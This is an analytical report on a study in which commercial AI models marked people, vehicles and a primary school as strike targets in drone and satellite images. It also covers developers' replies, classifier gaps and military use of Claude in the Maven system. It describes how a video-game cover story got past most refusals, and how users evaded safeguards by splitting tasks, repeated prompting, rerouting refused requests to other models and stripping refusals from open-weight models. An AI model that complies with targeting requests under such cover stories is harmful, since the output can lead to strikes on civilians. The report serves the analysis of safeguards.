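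The policy contains a likely explanation for why nothing blocked the researchers, though Maya Silva did not offer it in the comments that 24 Канал and EconoTimes carried. Anthropic distinguishes between monitoring, after which it may warn, restrict or ban a customer, and real-time safeguards, which can stop an answer and which it says cover "select domains". Customers with a legitimate need can apply to have these safeguards adjusted, and the policy names two programmes for this, for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but none for conventional weapons. Anthropic's written ban therefore appears to cover much more than its automatic blocks do.

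Maya Silva said that Anthropic blocks users when it notices this kind of behaviour, but did not say whether it had noticed Vals AI's activity. It had many chances to, since the Minab test alone involved 64 trials with Opus 5.5, half of them with the game framing, all asking for targets in the same Iranian town. If Anthropic's monitors had flagged the account, the company would have had good reason to mention it, because that would have strongly supported its point. Its silence is weak evidence that they had not. Vals AI, as an evaluation company, may also have an arrangement with the developers it tests, in which case their treatment of its account would be a poor guide to how they treat other users.

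Anthropic's penalties have meanwhile become slightly more graduated. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026) notes that the November text lists a warning before throttling, suspension and termination among the actions Anthropic may take, whereas the older text began with throttling. A warning makes sense for a customer who has misunderstood the rules on, say, financial advice. Anthropic seems very unlikely to stop at a warning for someone who is selecting people for attack, and the policy does not require it to.

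### The argument from unreliability

Maya Silva's remark about fully autonomous weapons repeats Anthropic's position in its dispute with the Pentagon. In a statement on the dispute, Anthropic wrote that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons. It also called partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and said that fully autonomous ones may one day prove critical to national defence. Anthropic thus objects to the present quality of the technology, but not in principle to AI that helps find targets or attacks them.

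Anthropic's response is only partly relevant to Vals AI's findings, because the researchers did not test control of a weapon. They also did not dispute that the models are unreliable. Opus 5.5 marked a primary school in 22 of 32 ordinary trials, which clearly illustrates Anthropic's point.

But unreliability will not deter every armed group, and an error-prone model does less harm if it refuses the work. In her reported comments, Maya Silva discussed users, the general state of the technology and future safeguards, but did not address why Opus 5.5 marked the school so much more often than the older Claude Opus 4.6, a difference Antipov had pointed out.

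### OpenAI

OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans told reporters that the company actively looks for misuse and stops it, including by suspending accounts that break its rules. According to 24 Канал, OpenAI is also developing further protections against misuse involving drones. EconoTimes describes the work as updates to the models' alignment, covering drones and drone software.

Anthropic's Maya Silva said outright that the examples in the report violate the company's rules. Evans was vaguer, saying that OpenAI suspends accounts that violate its rules. A request to mark soldiers and ambulances very probably does violate them, but he did not say so explicitly or specify which rule it would break.

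OpenAI's response offers the better remedy of the two. Jaff and Ozerov had asked for alignment training as well as new safeguards, and OpenAI has explicitly promised alignment updates. Such updates change how the model itself responds to requests, so by promising them OpenAI accepts, at least tacitly, that the models should have behaved differently.

OpenAI's promised update may not address some of what Vals AI found. It is supposed to cover drones, but the Minab test, in which OpenAI's models marked the school under the game framing, used satellite images. It is unclear whether OpenAI regards satellite images as part of the same problem. Vals AI did not test drone software, but earlier results from Andon Labs and Anthropic concerned models that write code for drones, so OpenAI may be responding to those as much as to the new study.

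The larger omission is that neither spokesman is reported to have mentioned the game framing, though Wilkins quotes Vals AI's statement that the trick was "almost always effective". Teaching GPT-6 Astra to refuse more drone requests would accomplish little if a false story could still get around the refusals, as it usually did in the tests.

### Google, DeepSeek, Moonshot and the others

The accounts that include company comments have none from Google, Meta, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi. News articles normally say when a company declined to comment or did not respond. 24 Канал and EconoTimes report neither, so their coverage does not show whether TechCrunch approached these developers or whether they refused to comment.

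An innocent explanation for the gap is that almost all the percentages the press reported were for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so reporters on deadline would ask those companies for comment. The coverage is still lopsided. 24 Канал named Google in the caption of its main picture but printed nothing from the company.

The missing replies matter most for Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the Chinese models that noted casualties in their reasoning and continued with the task. Moonshot and DeepSeek could have said whether they consider that a fault. They might also have found it harder to offer account suspension as an answer, as the American companies did, because a developer can't suspend users who download a model and run it on their own computers.

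### What the replies leave open

The table compares the two replies, as 24 Канал and EconoTimes report them, on the points that the Vals findings raise.

| Point | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes the results | No | No |
| States that the tested requests break its rules | Yes | Not directly |
| Explains why no classifier blocked them | No | No |
| Addresses the game framing | No | No |
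| New measures | Additional safeguards, not described | Protections against drone misuse, including alignment updates |
| Date | Soon | None given |
| Covers military customers | Not stated | Not stated |

Journalists shorten spokesmen's statements, so a "no" in the table may mean that a company addressed the point but an editor cut the sentence. Editors are less likely to have cut a denial of the results or a firm date, since either would have been news.

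Of these outlets, only 24 Канал raises the question of whether the new safeguards will apply to military use, and it writes that nobody knows. Under its policy, Anthropic can agree different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate to limit the harm. A defence ministry might therefore agree with Anthropic to buy a version without the safeguard that stops members of the public from marking soldiers in drone images. Anthropic also states that its prohibitions do not exclude any industry as a whole, so an arms manufacturer could presumably use Claude for payroll.

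OpenAI's position gives less reason to think its ordinary rules will constrain an army. Human Rights Watch reports in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that the company's agreement with the Pentagon permits "any lawful use". Evans mostly offered the suspension of accounts that break the public rules, which has little to do with a customer on those terms.

As of early December, neither company appears to have announced that its promised measures were in place or published a longer response to the study. In *Anthropic's prospectus*, published on 28 November on the website of the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) argued that the company's document for investors reveals the limits of AI safeguards and human oversight, with troubling implications for warfare. A prospectus has to warn investors about risks, so it tends to be franker than a comment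 to a reporter.

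## What the promised safeguards could and could not prevent

Vals AI worries most about groups such as militias. They usually can't commission software to find targets, as an army can, but they can open an account with a commercial AI company. Whether the promised safeguards would stop such a group depends on what it wants a model to do.

### Armed groups and training data

Jaff and Ozerov worry less about live drone guidance than about groups using a general model to label battlefield footage for a smaller targeting program. Small programs suit drones because, as Miller and Lohn (2023) pointed out in *Onboard AI*, drones lack the computing power and electricity that most of the best vision and language models need. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets because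 these models run on cheap onboard chips and engineers can retrain them quickly when conditions change. This also matters for the safeguards, because a group that needs only a small dataset may not need the labelling model for long.

Anthropic has already caught one team doing something close to this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on accounts that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a small Russia-based group, probably freelancers, who used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. They trained an image classifier on scraped Ukrainian combat footage, with separate classes for "enemy" and "friendly". Anthropic does not write that Claude labelled the footage, so the case doesn't confirm the exact route that worries Vals AI. It does show a team outside the armed forces training a program of this kind. (The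 team claimed to have Russian state funding, which Anthropic could not verify.)

The same report describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why.

Neither group consisted of beginners. Anthropic notes that the people in all four of its weapons-development cases already had access to the hardware and expertise in it. The documented cases therefore support the worry that a commercial model can replace the programmers a capable group lacks, which is narrower than the worry about armed groups in general. It remains unclear whether a model could help a group with no engineers at all.

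### What Anthropic measured in September

*Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 Combating Terrorism Center commentary on terrorist misuse of AI, distinguishes between a model having dangerous knowledge and being willing to give it to a terrorist. It finds no plans to systematically measure how leading models respond to requests for help with terrorism. The Anthropic study that Jaff and Ozerov cite measured ability. Vals AI measured willingness, but only for a narrow task and without presenting the user as a terrorist.

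That study, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), came out on 10 September alongside the misuse report. In its first half, which concerns finding people, models had to work out which social media accounts belonged to the same person, using invented material about protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. A typical sample was about 37,000 words long. Anthropic estimates that an analyst would need two and a half hours just to read it, whereas Claude Mythos Preview produced a full assessment in about 11 minutes.

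Models also had to guess where a photograph was taken, and to use a week of Twitter users' posts to guess where those users lived. The study's second half tested whether models could write flight software for a simulated drone. In one task, the drone had to hit a vehicle. The model wrote the code, received the results of each simulated flight and revised the code. Each trial had twelve launches.

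| Model | Photographs, median error | Users' homes, median error | Simulated launches that hit the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 20.1 km | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 20.9 km | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 21.7 km | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 31.3 km | 0.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 26.4 km | 1.6% |

The photograph results are the most impressive. Anthropic compares them with a median error of 151 km for the top players of GeoGuessr, a game about guessing locations from street pictures. The two Mythos models beat the players by a wide margin, though the comparison is rough because the players saw different images and could move around in them.

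An estimate that is 20 km off usually identifies the metropolitan area where someone lives, but not the street. At least one model reliably came within a kilometre of the home for 135 of the 1,697 Twitter users (8%). Most of those 135 had named a place such as a dormitory or a street, and Anthropic attributes 23 of the 135 results mostly to luck.

The last column combines nine settings that vary widely in difficulty. Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches, but no model could reliably hit a camouflaged vehicle or one taking evasive action. Anthropic also tested dropping a payload and flying without dependable GPS. The better models managed the easy versions of both tasks and mostly failed the hardest ones.

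In the vehicle test, Anthropic marked the target in the first picture for the model, whereas Vals AI asked models to mark the target themselves. The two studies therefore cover neighbouring steps in the kill chain, but nobody has shown one model doing both reliably.

Anthropic acknowledges that it used simulations, that it did not measure how much a model adds to what a group could do without one, and that real groups still need materials and equipment. It also regards the scores as a lower bound on what the models can do, because they worked without internet access or a human partner. The absolute hit rates are probably a poor guide to performance on a battlefield, where cameras, weather and targets all differ from the simulation. The ranking of models is more informative, because all of them faced the same simulated conditions. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, did about as well as Sonnet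 5 on photographs but was well behind the best Claude models at flight software.

### Why no classifier stopped Vals AI

Anthropic announced in both September publications that it had added new classifiers to detect and block requests related to weapons development. Two months later, Vals AI reported that no classifier had blocked any of its requests, including those to Claude.

No developer appears to have explained publicly what its safeguards could and could not prevent. Anthropic's misuse report gives the intended scope of its classifiers as "high-yield explosives and weapons development". In the capability study, Anthropic predicts that the classifiers will be imperfect because the engineering skills involved also have peaceful uses. The study's summary mentions misuse for surveillance as well as weapons development, then refers to new classifiers that block "such misuse", so a reader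 could reasonably have expected them to cover surveillance too.

The most likely explanation is a gap in scope, though this is conjecture. Writing guidance code is clearly weapons development, while drawing a box around a soldier in a photograph looks more like operating a weapon or ordinary image labelling. It becomes development if somebody uses the boxes to train a targeting program, but a classifier that examines one request at a time cannot detect how the boxes will be used later.

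It is also possible that the classifiers mainly process text and give little weight to pictures, or that they scored the requests as suspicious but below the threshold for blocking. Anthropic may also have treated an evaluation company's account differently from an ordinary customer's. No direct evidence supports any of these explanations, and none accounts for why the other seven developers' models also answered without a block. Some of those developers may have no classifier for conventional weapons.

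Vals AI could have narrowed this down by asking Claude for weapons software from the same account as a control. If that request had been blocked, the researchers would have known that the classifier was switched on but did not cover target marking. Anthropic could settle the matter more easily by stating whether its classifiers examine images and whether they cover targeting.

### Refusals

A model refuses before the user has received anything. It bases the refusal on the request, the pictures and the earlier conversation, so it can take account of details that a simple filter would miss, such as raised hands.

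Almost all the model's information about the situation comes from the user. It can't check whether a battlefield belongs to a game, and presenting the task as a game got past most refusals. It also normally has no access to what the same person asked in another session. Anthropic describes an Iranian user building malicious software and phishing pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less well once the user broke the work into smaller tasks. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request, then gave way when the user kept prompting.

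The alignment updates OpenAI has promised would work at this level. They could deter a casual user, and they might have stopped some of the plain requests in the Vals tests. To deal with the game framing as well, OpenAI would have to train its models to treat a picture of wounded soldiers in much the same way whatever story comes with it. That is harder than teaching them to refuse when somebody mentions a drone.

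A user can also label footage with a model that sometimes refuses, because a model that refuses one picture in three still labels the other two.

### Blocking classifiers

A blocking classifier is separate from the model that talks with the user, so a developer can retrain it without changing that model, and the user can't argue with it. A cover story may still lead it to misclassify a request if it gives weight to what the user writes. If Anthropic's promised additional safeguards include a new classifier, they would need testing against the game framing too.

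The best evidence of what classifiers can achieve comes from biology, where Anthropic has used them for longer. In one case from the misuse report, a researcher spent weeks planning work on bird flu with Claude. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of research, so all the exchanges took place on its weakest models. This did not end the misuse, but Anthropic judges that the researcher got much less help as a result.

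The same approach would probably achieve less against target marking. Planning virus experiments takes expert knowledge that weak models lack, but finding a tank in a clear picture doesn't, so a weaker model may be good enough.

In another biology case, the operator of a platform for life scientists, some with military connections, set it up to send requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. Some of the requests blocked by one company's classifier can therefore end up at another company. Vals AI found no blocks at any of the eight developers, so a group turned away by one would currently have seven others to try.

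The computer security specialist Eric Rescorla (2026) argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated users isn't practical. The biology platform supports that view. His view still allows for safeguards that stop people who are unwilling or unable to make much effort, and the only effort the Vals tests required was a sentence about a video game.

### Monitoring and bans

Monitoring can reveal misuse that refusals and classifiers miss in a single exchange. Investigators can compare sessions, connect accounts and check where traffic comes from. The Yemeni cell hid the purpose of its software and split the work so that no single session revealed it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but missed others, and the company had to conduct an internal investigation to piece the programme together.

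This sort of investigation depends on a trail of activity, so a developer has grounds to ban an account only after someone has used it suspiciously. The Russia-based drone team began its project in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic's report covers activity that the company disrupted up to August, so the team may have worked for as long as three and a half months before Anthropic intervened. The team used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work, from which an investigator would have learned little.

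A ban also can't take back what the user has already received. By the time Anthropic acted, the Yemeni cell had built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude. In Mali, a consultant had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform runs on local computers with a local model. Similarly, if a group had already downloaded a set of labelled images, closing its account would only stop it from getting more.

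Some users also return after being banned. The operator of the biology platform returned within days and, within weeks, was using subscriptions registered under new identities.

Account suspension, which both Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned in their replies, does more damage to a project that still depends on the model. The Yemeni cell needed Claude again when its rocket failed, and losing access then would have hurt more than losing it after a successful test. Suspension is therefore useful against long engineering projects but does little to stop a short labelling job. Investigations can also alert governments and other AI companies, which a refusal doesn't do.

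### Models that anyone can download

Every kind of monitoring described so far depends on the developer's servers, but users can copy an open-weight model's files to their own computers. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* explains that publishing them lets other people reuse, modify and adapt the model.

A developer that has released a model's files doesn't see how private copies are used, and it has no account to suspend or connection to cut off. Its licence may prohibit military use, but to enforce that against an armed group, the developer would have to find out about the use and then take the group to court. The developer can ban customers from its own hosted version, but they can still download the files.

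A blocking classifier offers little help either, because whoever runs the copy decides whether to run the classifier too. The effects of refusal training remain in the copied files, but people who can modify a model can also weaken its refusals. The Combating Terrorism Center commentary calls this the "abliteration problem" in its title.

The largest open-weight models still need expensive servers, and a group that rents servers is subject to the hosting company's rules. But some users already run local models alongside commercial ones. In another of Anthropic's cases, a China-based researcher building software to suppress air defences used Claude together with a model on an internal network.

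How much this undermines the promised safeguards depends on how far the open-weight models lag behind. Anthropic found that Kimi K3 was far behind its own best models at writing flight software, so restricting Claude may keep something valuable from a weapons engineer. The gap was much smaller for locating people from their posts. Vals AI did not specifically evaluate how accurately models mark targets, so its tests don't show how much worse off a group would be with a downloaded model.

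### Rescuers, reporters and game developers

A developer could prevent most target marking by having its models refuse to find people or vehicles in any aerial picture, but this would also block a good deal of legitimate work. A rescue team searching a flooded valley may ask whether a drone image shows people, which is almost exactly what the models in the survey flight had to report. A journalist checking a claim about an attack may need to identify tanks and ambulances in satellite images. A mine-clearance organisation looks for munitions in pictures of former battlefields. Some users who say they are making a war game are also telling the truth.

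Legitimate requests also vastly outnumber harmful ones, presumably, and this makes even an accurate classifier hard to use. Suppose that a developer receives 1,000,000 image requests, of which 100 seek targets for real attacks. Its classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. (All the numbers in this example are invented, including those for the further checks below.)

The classifier catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests and misses five. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 requests, or 9,999, so fewer than one in a hundred of its 10,094 alarms is correct. At two minutes each, checking every alarm would take staff about 336 hours. If the developer blocked every flagged request automatically, it would turn away 9,999 innocent ones. Many of these would come from the rescuers, journalists and mine-clearance teams whose pictures most resemble the harmful ones, and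 a mistaken block during a flood could lead to deaths.

The developer could send flagged requests to a second, slower check. If this check confirms 80% of the correct alarms and only 1% of the false ones, the result is much better, as the middle row of the table shows. The last row assumes that the second check tends to make the same mistakes as the classifier and confirms 20% of the false alarms.

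| Method | Harmful requests flagged | Innocent requests flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| With an independent second check | 76 | About 100 | 43% |
| With a second check that makes similar mistakes | 76 | About 2,000 | 3.7% |

The second check reduces false alarms but increases the number of harmful requests that get through from five to 24. It also has to use different information from the classifier. If both use the same picture of people lying on the ground, both may misclassify a rescue as a strike.

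An account's history provides some of that information. Suppose that the 100 harmful requests come from two accounts, with 50 each, and that the innocent ones come from 99,990 accounts, with ten each. If the developer reviews only accounts with at least three flags, both harmful accounts will almost certainly qualify. If false alarms occur at random, an innocent account has roughly a 0.011% chance of getting three or more, so about 11 innocent accounts will qualify too. Staff would then examine about 13 accounts instead of 10,094 alarms.

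Some accounts would set off more false alarms than others, though. A mine-clearance charity whose pictures triggered the classifier half the time would have about a 95% chance of getting at least three flags in ten requests. If the list of flagged accounts is short, a reviewer can at least contact the charity, and the developer could then exempt it, much as Anthropic already adjusts safeguards for approved customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

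The group seeking targets can also adapt. If it spreads its 100 requests over 100 accounts, no account will reach three flags, and the developer will have to connect the accounts in some other way. Even if the group keeps to two accounts, a review that comes a week after the flags may be too late to stop it from receiving all 100 answers.

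## Whether tests of public models apply to armed forces' systems

Vals AI tested the versions that anyone can buy, so its results might reveal little about military systems. An armed force can sign a contract, run the model on its own classified networks and connect it to software that outsiders never see. It doesn't have to hide from a developer's monitors or spread its requests over a hundred accounts. But the US military has reportedly used Claude in a war, and the school in the satellite test was among the first places the military hit.

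### Claude in the Maven system

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017. Democracy Now! reports that Google, an early partner, left after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a protest letter, and that the data company Palantir then took over. Today's Maven Smart System is a platform hosting many separate tools. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists tools for combining intelligence, recognising and tracking objects, comparing courses of action, matching weapons to targets and estimating harm to civilians.

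Accounts of Claude's role on this platform differ. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Both may be describing the same output, a list of places for officers to examine, but how Claude produces that list affects whether the Vals tests apply. Suggesting targets from pictures would be much like what Claude Opus 5.5 did with the images of Minab, whereas pulling place names out of intelligence reports might not involve pictures at all.

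The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) mentions reports that American forces also used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. It quotes Anthropic's list of Claude's military uses, which includes intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. The list does not mention targeting, but it ends with "and more". Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that Maven now includes xAI's Grok, so Claude is no longer the only commercial model involved.

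The armed forces also seem to have received models from the same families as the public. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American defence programmes that use language models, including Claude, which was on a cloud service for classified work from November 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was cleared for classified use in January 2025, when ordinary ChatGPT users had it too. If the developers changed only the hosting and the usage rules, a military Claude would read a satellite image just as the public one does. This is the best argument for applying the Vals results to armed forces' systems, but no public evidence shows how much else the developers changed.

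### AI's part in the Minab strike

The most detailed account of how AI contributed to the strike is a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises it. Military records still labelled the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some staff at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

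Bloomberg's sources also said that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems did not share the information.

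The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, is too strong. The article lists over-reliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. As far as these accounts show, the Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked in March whether AI had played a role, Central Command declined to comment because of the investigation. By 23 October the investigation's findings were still unpublished, and Bloomberg had reported that senior officials planned to hold them back until after the November midterm elections. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, notes that as of June the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm there.

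The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. This fits Bloomberg's account, in which Maven informed human decisions and did not order the attack. RUSI calls the apparent cause, faulty historical data, a human error, but considers it almost certain that AI tools helped with tracking, modelling or choosing weapons for this target.

Bloomberg's reporting makes it likely that software put the school on a list and that people trusted the list too much, but it does not establish that the software was Claude. Maven could have copied an old label from a database into a list of recommendations without using a language model to assess the site.

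The reported mistake also differs from the one Vals AI measured. Opus 5.5 often marked the school even though it had recent pictures of the site, while Bloomberg's sources described a wrong label in a record. Even a system that interprets images perfectly can rely on a wrong label if nobody gives it a recent picture.

The Vals result may matter more for the changes the military made next. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. If that verification means asking a general model whether a recent image still shows a military site, a model that often marks a school as a target is a worrying choice. The model might do better when asked to look for schools than for targets, so the 69% isn't an estimate of how often such a check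 would fail. Central Command has not disclosed publicly which AI it uses for verification.

### Specialised software for pictures

In *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, Van Roo argues against applying public test results to Maven because of how the system divides its work. Van Roo worked on Project Maven from 2018 to 2020 and now runs a company that sells AI systems to the Pentagon. He writes that before Palantir added Claude in late 2024, Maven already searched satellite and drone images with dedicated vision models trained on at least four million labelled military objects. By his account, Claude mainly let officers question the system in ordinary language and helped process documents. He says it did not run the image software, pair weapons with targets or calculate how to fire them.

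One practical reason for this division is that a dedicated detector can process more than 80 frames a second, while a language model takes seconds to process one image. An army with such a detector gains little by asking Claude to draw boxes around tanks, the task that made up most of the Vals drone test.

Van Roo also estimates how much a language model could improve accuracy at each step, compared with a system that already works well. He calls the numbers illustrative.

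| Step | Accuracy without a language model | Possible gain from one |
|---|---|---|
| Identify people and objects of interest | 80–85% | 4–7 points |
| Locate them | 85–90% | 1–2 points |
| Filter to lawful targets | 65–75% | 5–10 points |
| Set priorities | 75–80% | 4–6 points |
| Assign to units and fire | 85–95% | Effectively none |

These figures are a specialist's guesses, and he tells readers to take into account that his firm's business rests on the idea that the software around the models matters more than the models themselves. The pattern is more useful than the numbers. He expects a language model to help most with separating lawful targets from protected places, because that means comparing rules, legal opinions and reports about civilians. He also thinks failure is most lethal at this step. The Minab test comes closest to measuring it, because the researchers counted how often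 a model marked a protected building. But they gave the models pictures without the legal guidance and intelligence reports that an officer would presumably have.

Van Roo thinks the greater gain is speed. He cites figures showing that a senior targeting officer handles 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. At that pace, the error rate would have to fall by more than 62.5% for the officer to make fewer mistakes per hour. A somewhat more accurate system can therefore still produce more wrong targets in a day.

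Specialised software also has serious weaknesses. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Maven may have improved since then, but an army's software does not necessarily make fewer mistakes than the models Vals tested.

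Van Roo describes another danger that the Vals tests did not cover. In a database, an officer can see that a field is empty or that somebody last checked an entry in 2013. A language model may turn the same entry into a confident paragraph and leave out when it was last checked. He doesn't know whether this happened at Minab. If it did, the fault lay in how Claude summarised records, and a test of how it reads pictures would have missed it.

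### What the Congressional Research Service wrote

In its article on the Vals findings, 24 Канал reports that the Pentagon does not yet use frontier models directly in autonomous weapons, attributing this to the Congressional Research Service. The service's briefing says only that the department "is not publicly known to be using" Claude or any other frontier model in such weapons, which does not rule out secret programmes. The briefing also dates from 21 April, seven months before the Vals report, and the Pentagon has since made new agreements with AI companies.

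The Congressional Research Service's statement concerns only autonomous weapons. It is a good reason not to read the Vals report as evidence about existing American drones, but it doesn't apply to decision-support systems such as Maven, which proposes targets to people. Claude could have worked on every target list of the war and the statement would still be true.

There are technical reasons to think the statement is true. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* compares the problem with driverless cars, whose makers collected millions of miles of driving data to get them working in limited areas. General models such as Claude and ChatGPT would probably need similarly extensive training before they could control a weapon.

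### The quarrel over lawful use

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Congressional Research Service, a dispute began when Anthropic asked how the department was using Claude. Officials worried that the company might disapprove of some uses and try to limit them. The Pentagon reportedly asked its AI suppliers to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policy, but insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

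The second exception covers something the US government is otherwise free to do. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports. The Pentagon's directive on such weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can meet this requirement by assessing the situation and deploying a weapon that then picks its own targets. A weapon that ran on a commercial model could therefore be lawful if it passed the Pentagon's review. Congress has not legislated on how reliable an AI model must be, and the Pentagon can change its own directive but must notify the defence committees within 30 days.

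On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, bar defence contractors from working with it and phase out its products within six months. The Council on Foreign Relations observed that the Pentagon kept using the technology across its classified systems during the war, despite treating it as a security threat.

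Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a federal judge in California found the designation "unlawful retaliation". Popular AI (2026) stresses in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that the judge, Rita Lin, left the department free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) explains that Anthropic was also fighting a second designation, made under a different statute, in the federal appeals court in Washington. That court sided with the Pentagon in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that one judge dissented and that Anthropic was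 weighing its options.

24 Канал reports that Anthropic now has no contract with the Pentagon, while OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) do. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) dates Google's agreement to April. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* reports that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from Google, xAI and six other technology companies in classified systems.

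These contracts make the press's ranking of developers a poor guide to military risk. Opus 5.5 marked the school most often, but its developer has no Pentagon contract. The company behind GPT-6 Astra, which usually refused the ordinary drone requests, has an agreement that permits any lawful use. The public model's refusals would protect people in a war zone only if the military version also refused.

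### Why refusals matter less to an army

When a model refuses a request, a defence ministry can complain to its supplier, whereas a member of the public has to rephrase the request, lie or try another model.

The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* quotes a Pentagon memorandum that requires officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days. They must also choose models whose usage policies do not restrict lawful military work. The memorandum describes the risk of "imperfect alignment" as smaller than the risk of moving too slowly. The New American is a partisan magazine, but the quotations are specific and are consistent with the Congressional Research Service's account of the negotiations.

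Deleting a clause from a usage policy doesn't change how a model behaves, so a military customer could still run into refusals that come from training. To avoid them, the developer could train a more cooperative version, or a contractor could adapt an open-weight model. Drinkall's list includes one such adaptation, Defense Llama, which Scale AI made from Meta's Llama 3 for military planning, though the list doesn't record whether this reduced refusals. Officers could also tell the model truthfully that they are authorised to select military targets, which might be enough to avoid a refusal without any story about a game. A dedicated vision model has no refusals to remove, because it only returns boxes around whatever its makers trained it to recognise.

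The trials with the game framing are probably the better comparison for a military version that rarely refuses, since they suggest what the models do when they don't refuse. Those trials' rates could be too high for a model that acts more cautiously when its input indicates that the danger is real, or too low for one that its developer has trained to favor finding targets.

If a military model seldom refuses, protection for civilians depends on how accurate its answers are and on the people who check the targets.

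### Earlier tests

Penn, a marketing consultant who writes about AI, tested commercial models on Minab before Vals AI did. *Could AI Have Recommended Bombing an Iranian School?* describes how, soon after the strike, he gave five models an unlabelled satellite image of the school. He asked them to describe it in detail and in particular to say whether they saw military or police activity. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took it for a military or police site. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model Qwen3.5 Plus did not, and Qwen identified the place exactly.

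Penn concluded that three of the four American models would agree to bomb the school if a military or police installation counted as a valid target. His trial can't support that, because he asked what was in the picture, not whether anyone should attack it. His question also encouraged the models to find soldiers, and he reports only one answer from each. A military complex was next door, so a model could have been partly right, depending on how much of the surroundings the image included.

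Opus 4.6 identified a military site in Penn's trial but rarely marked the school in Vals AI's later tests, probably because it would describe the place but tended not to mark targets. That would fit the suspicion that Anthropic's older models did well because they refused to mark targets, not because they recognized schools better, though a single answer is very thin evidence.

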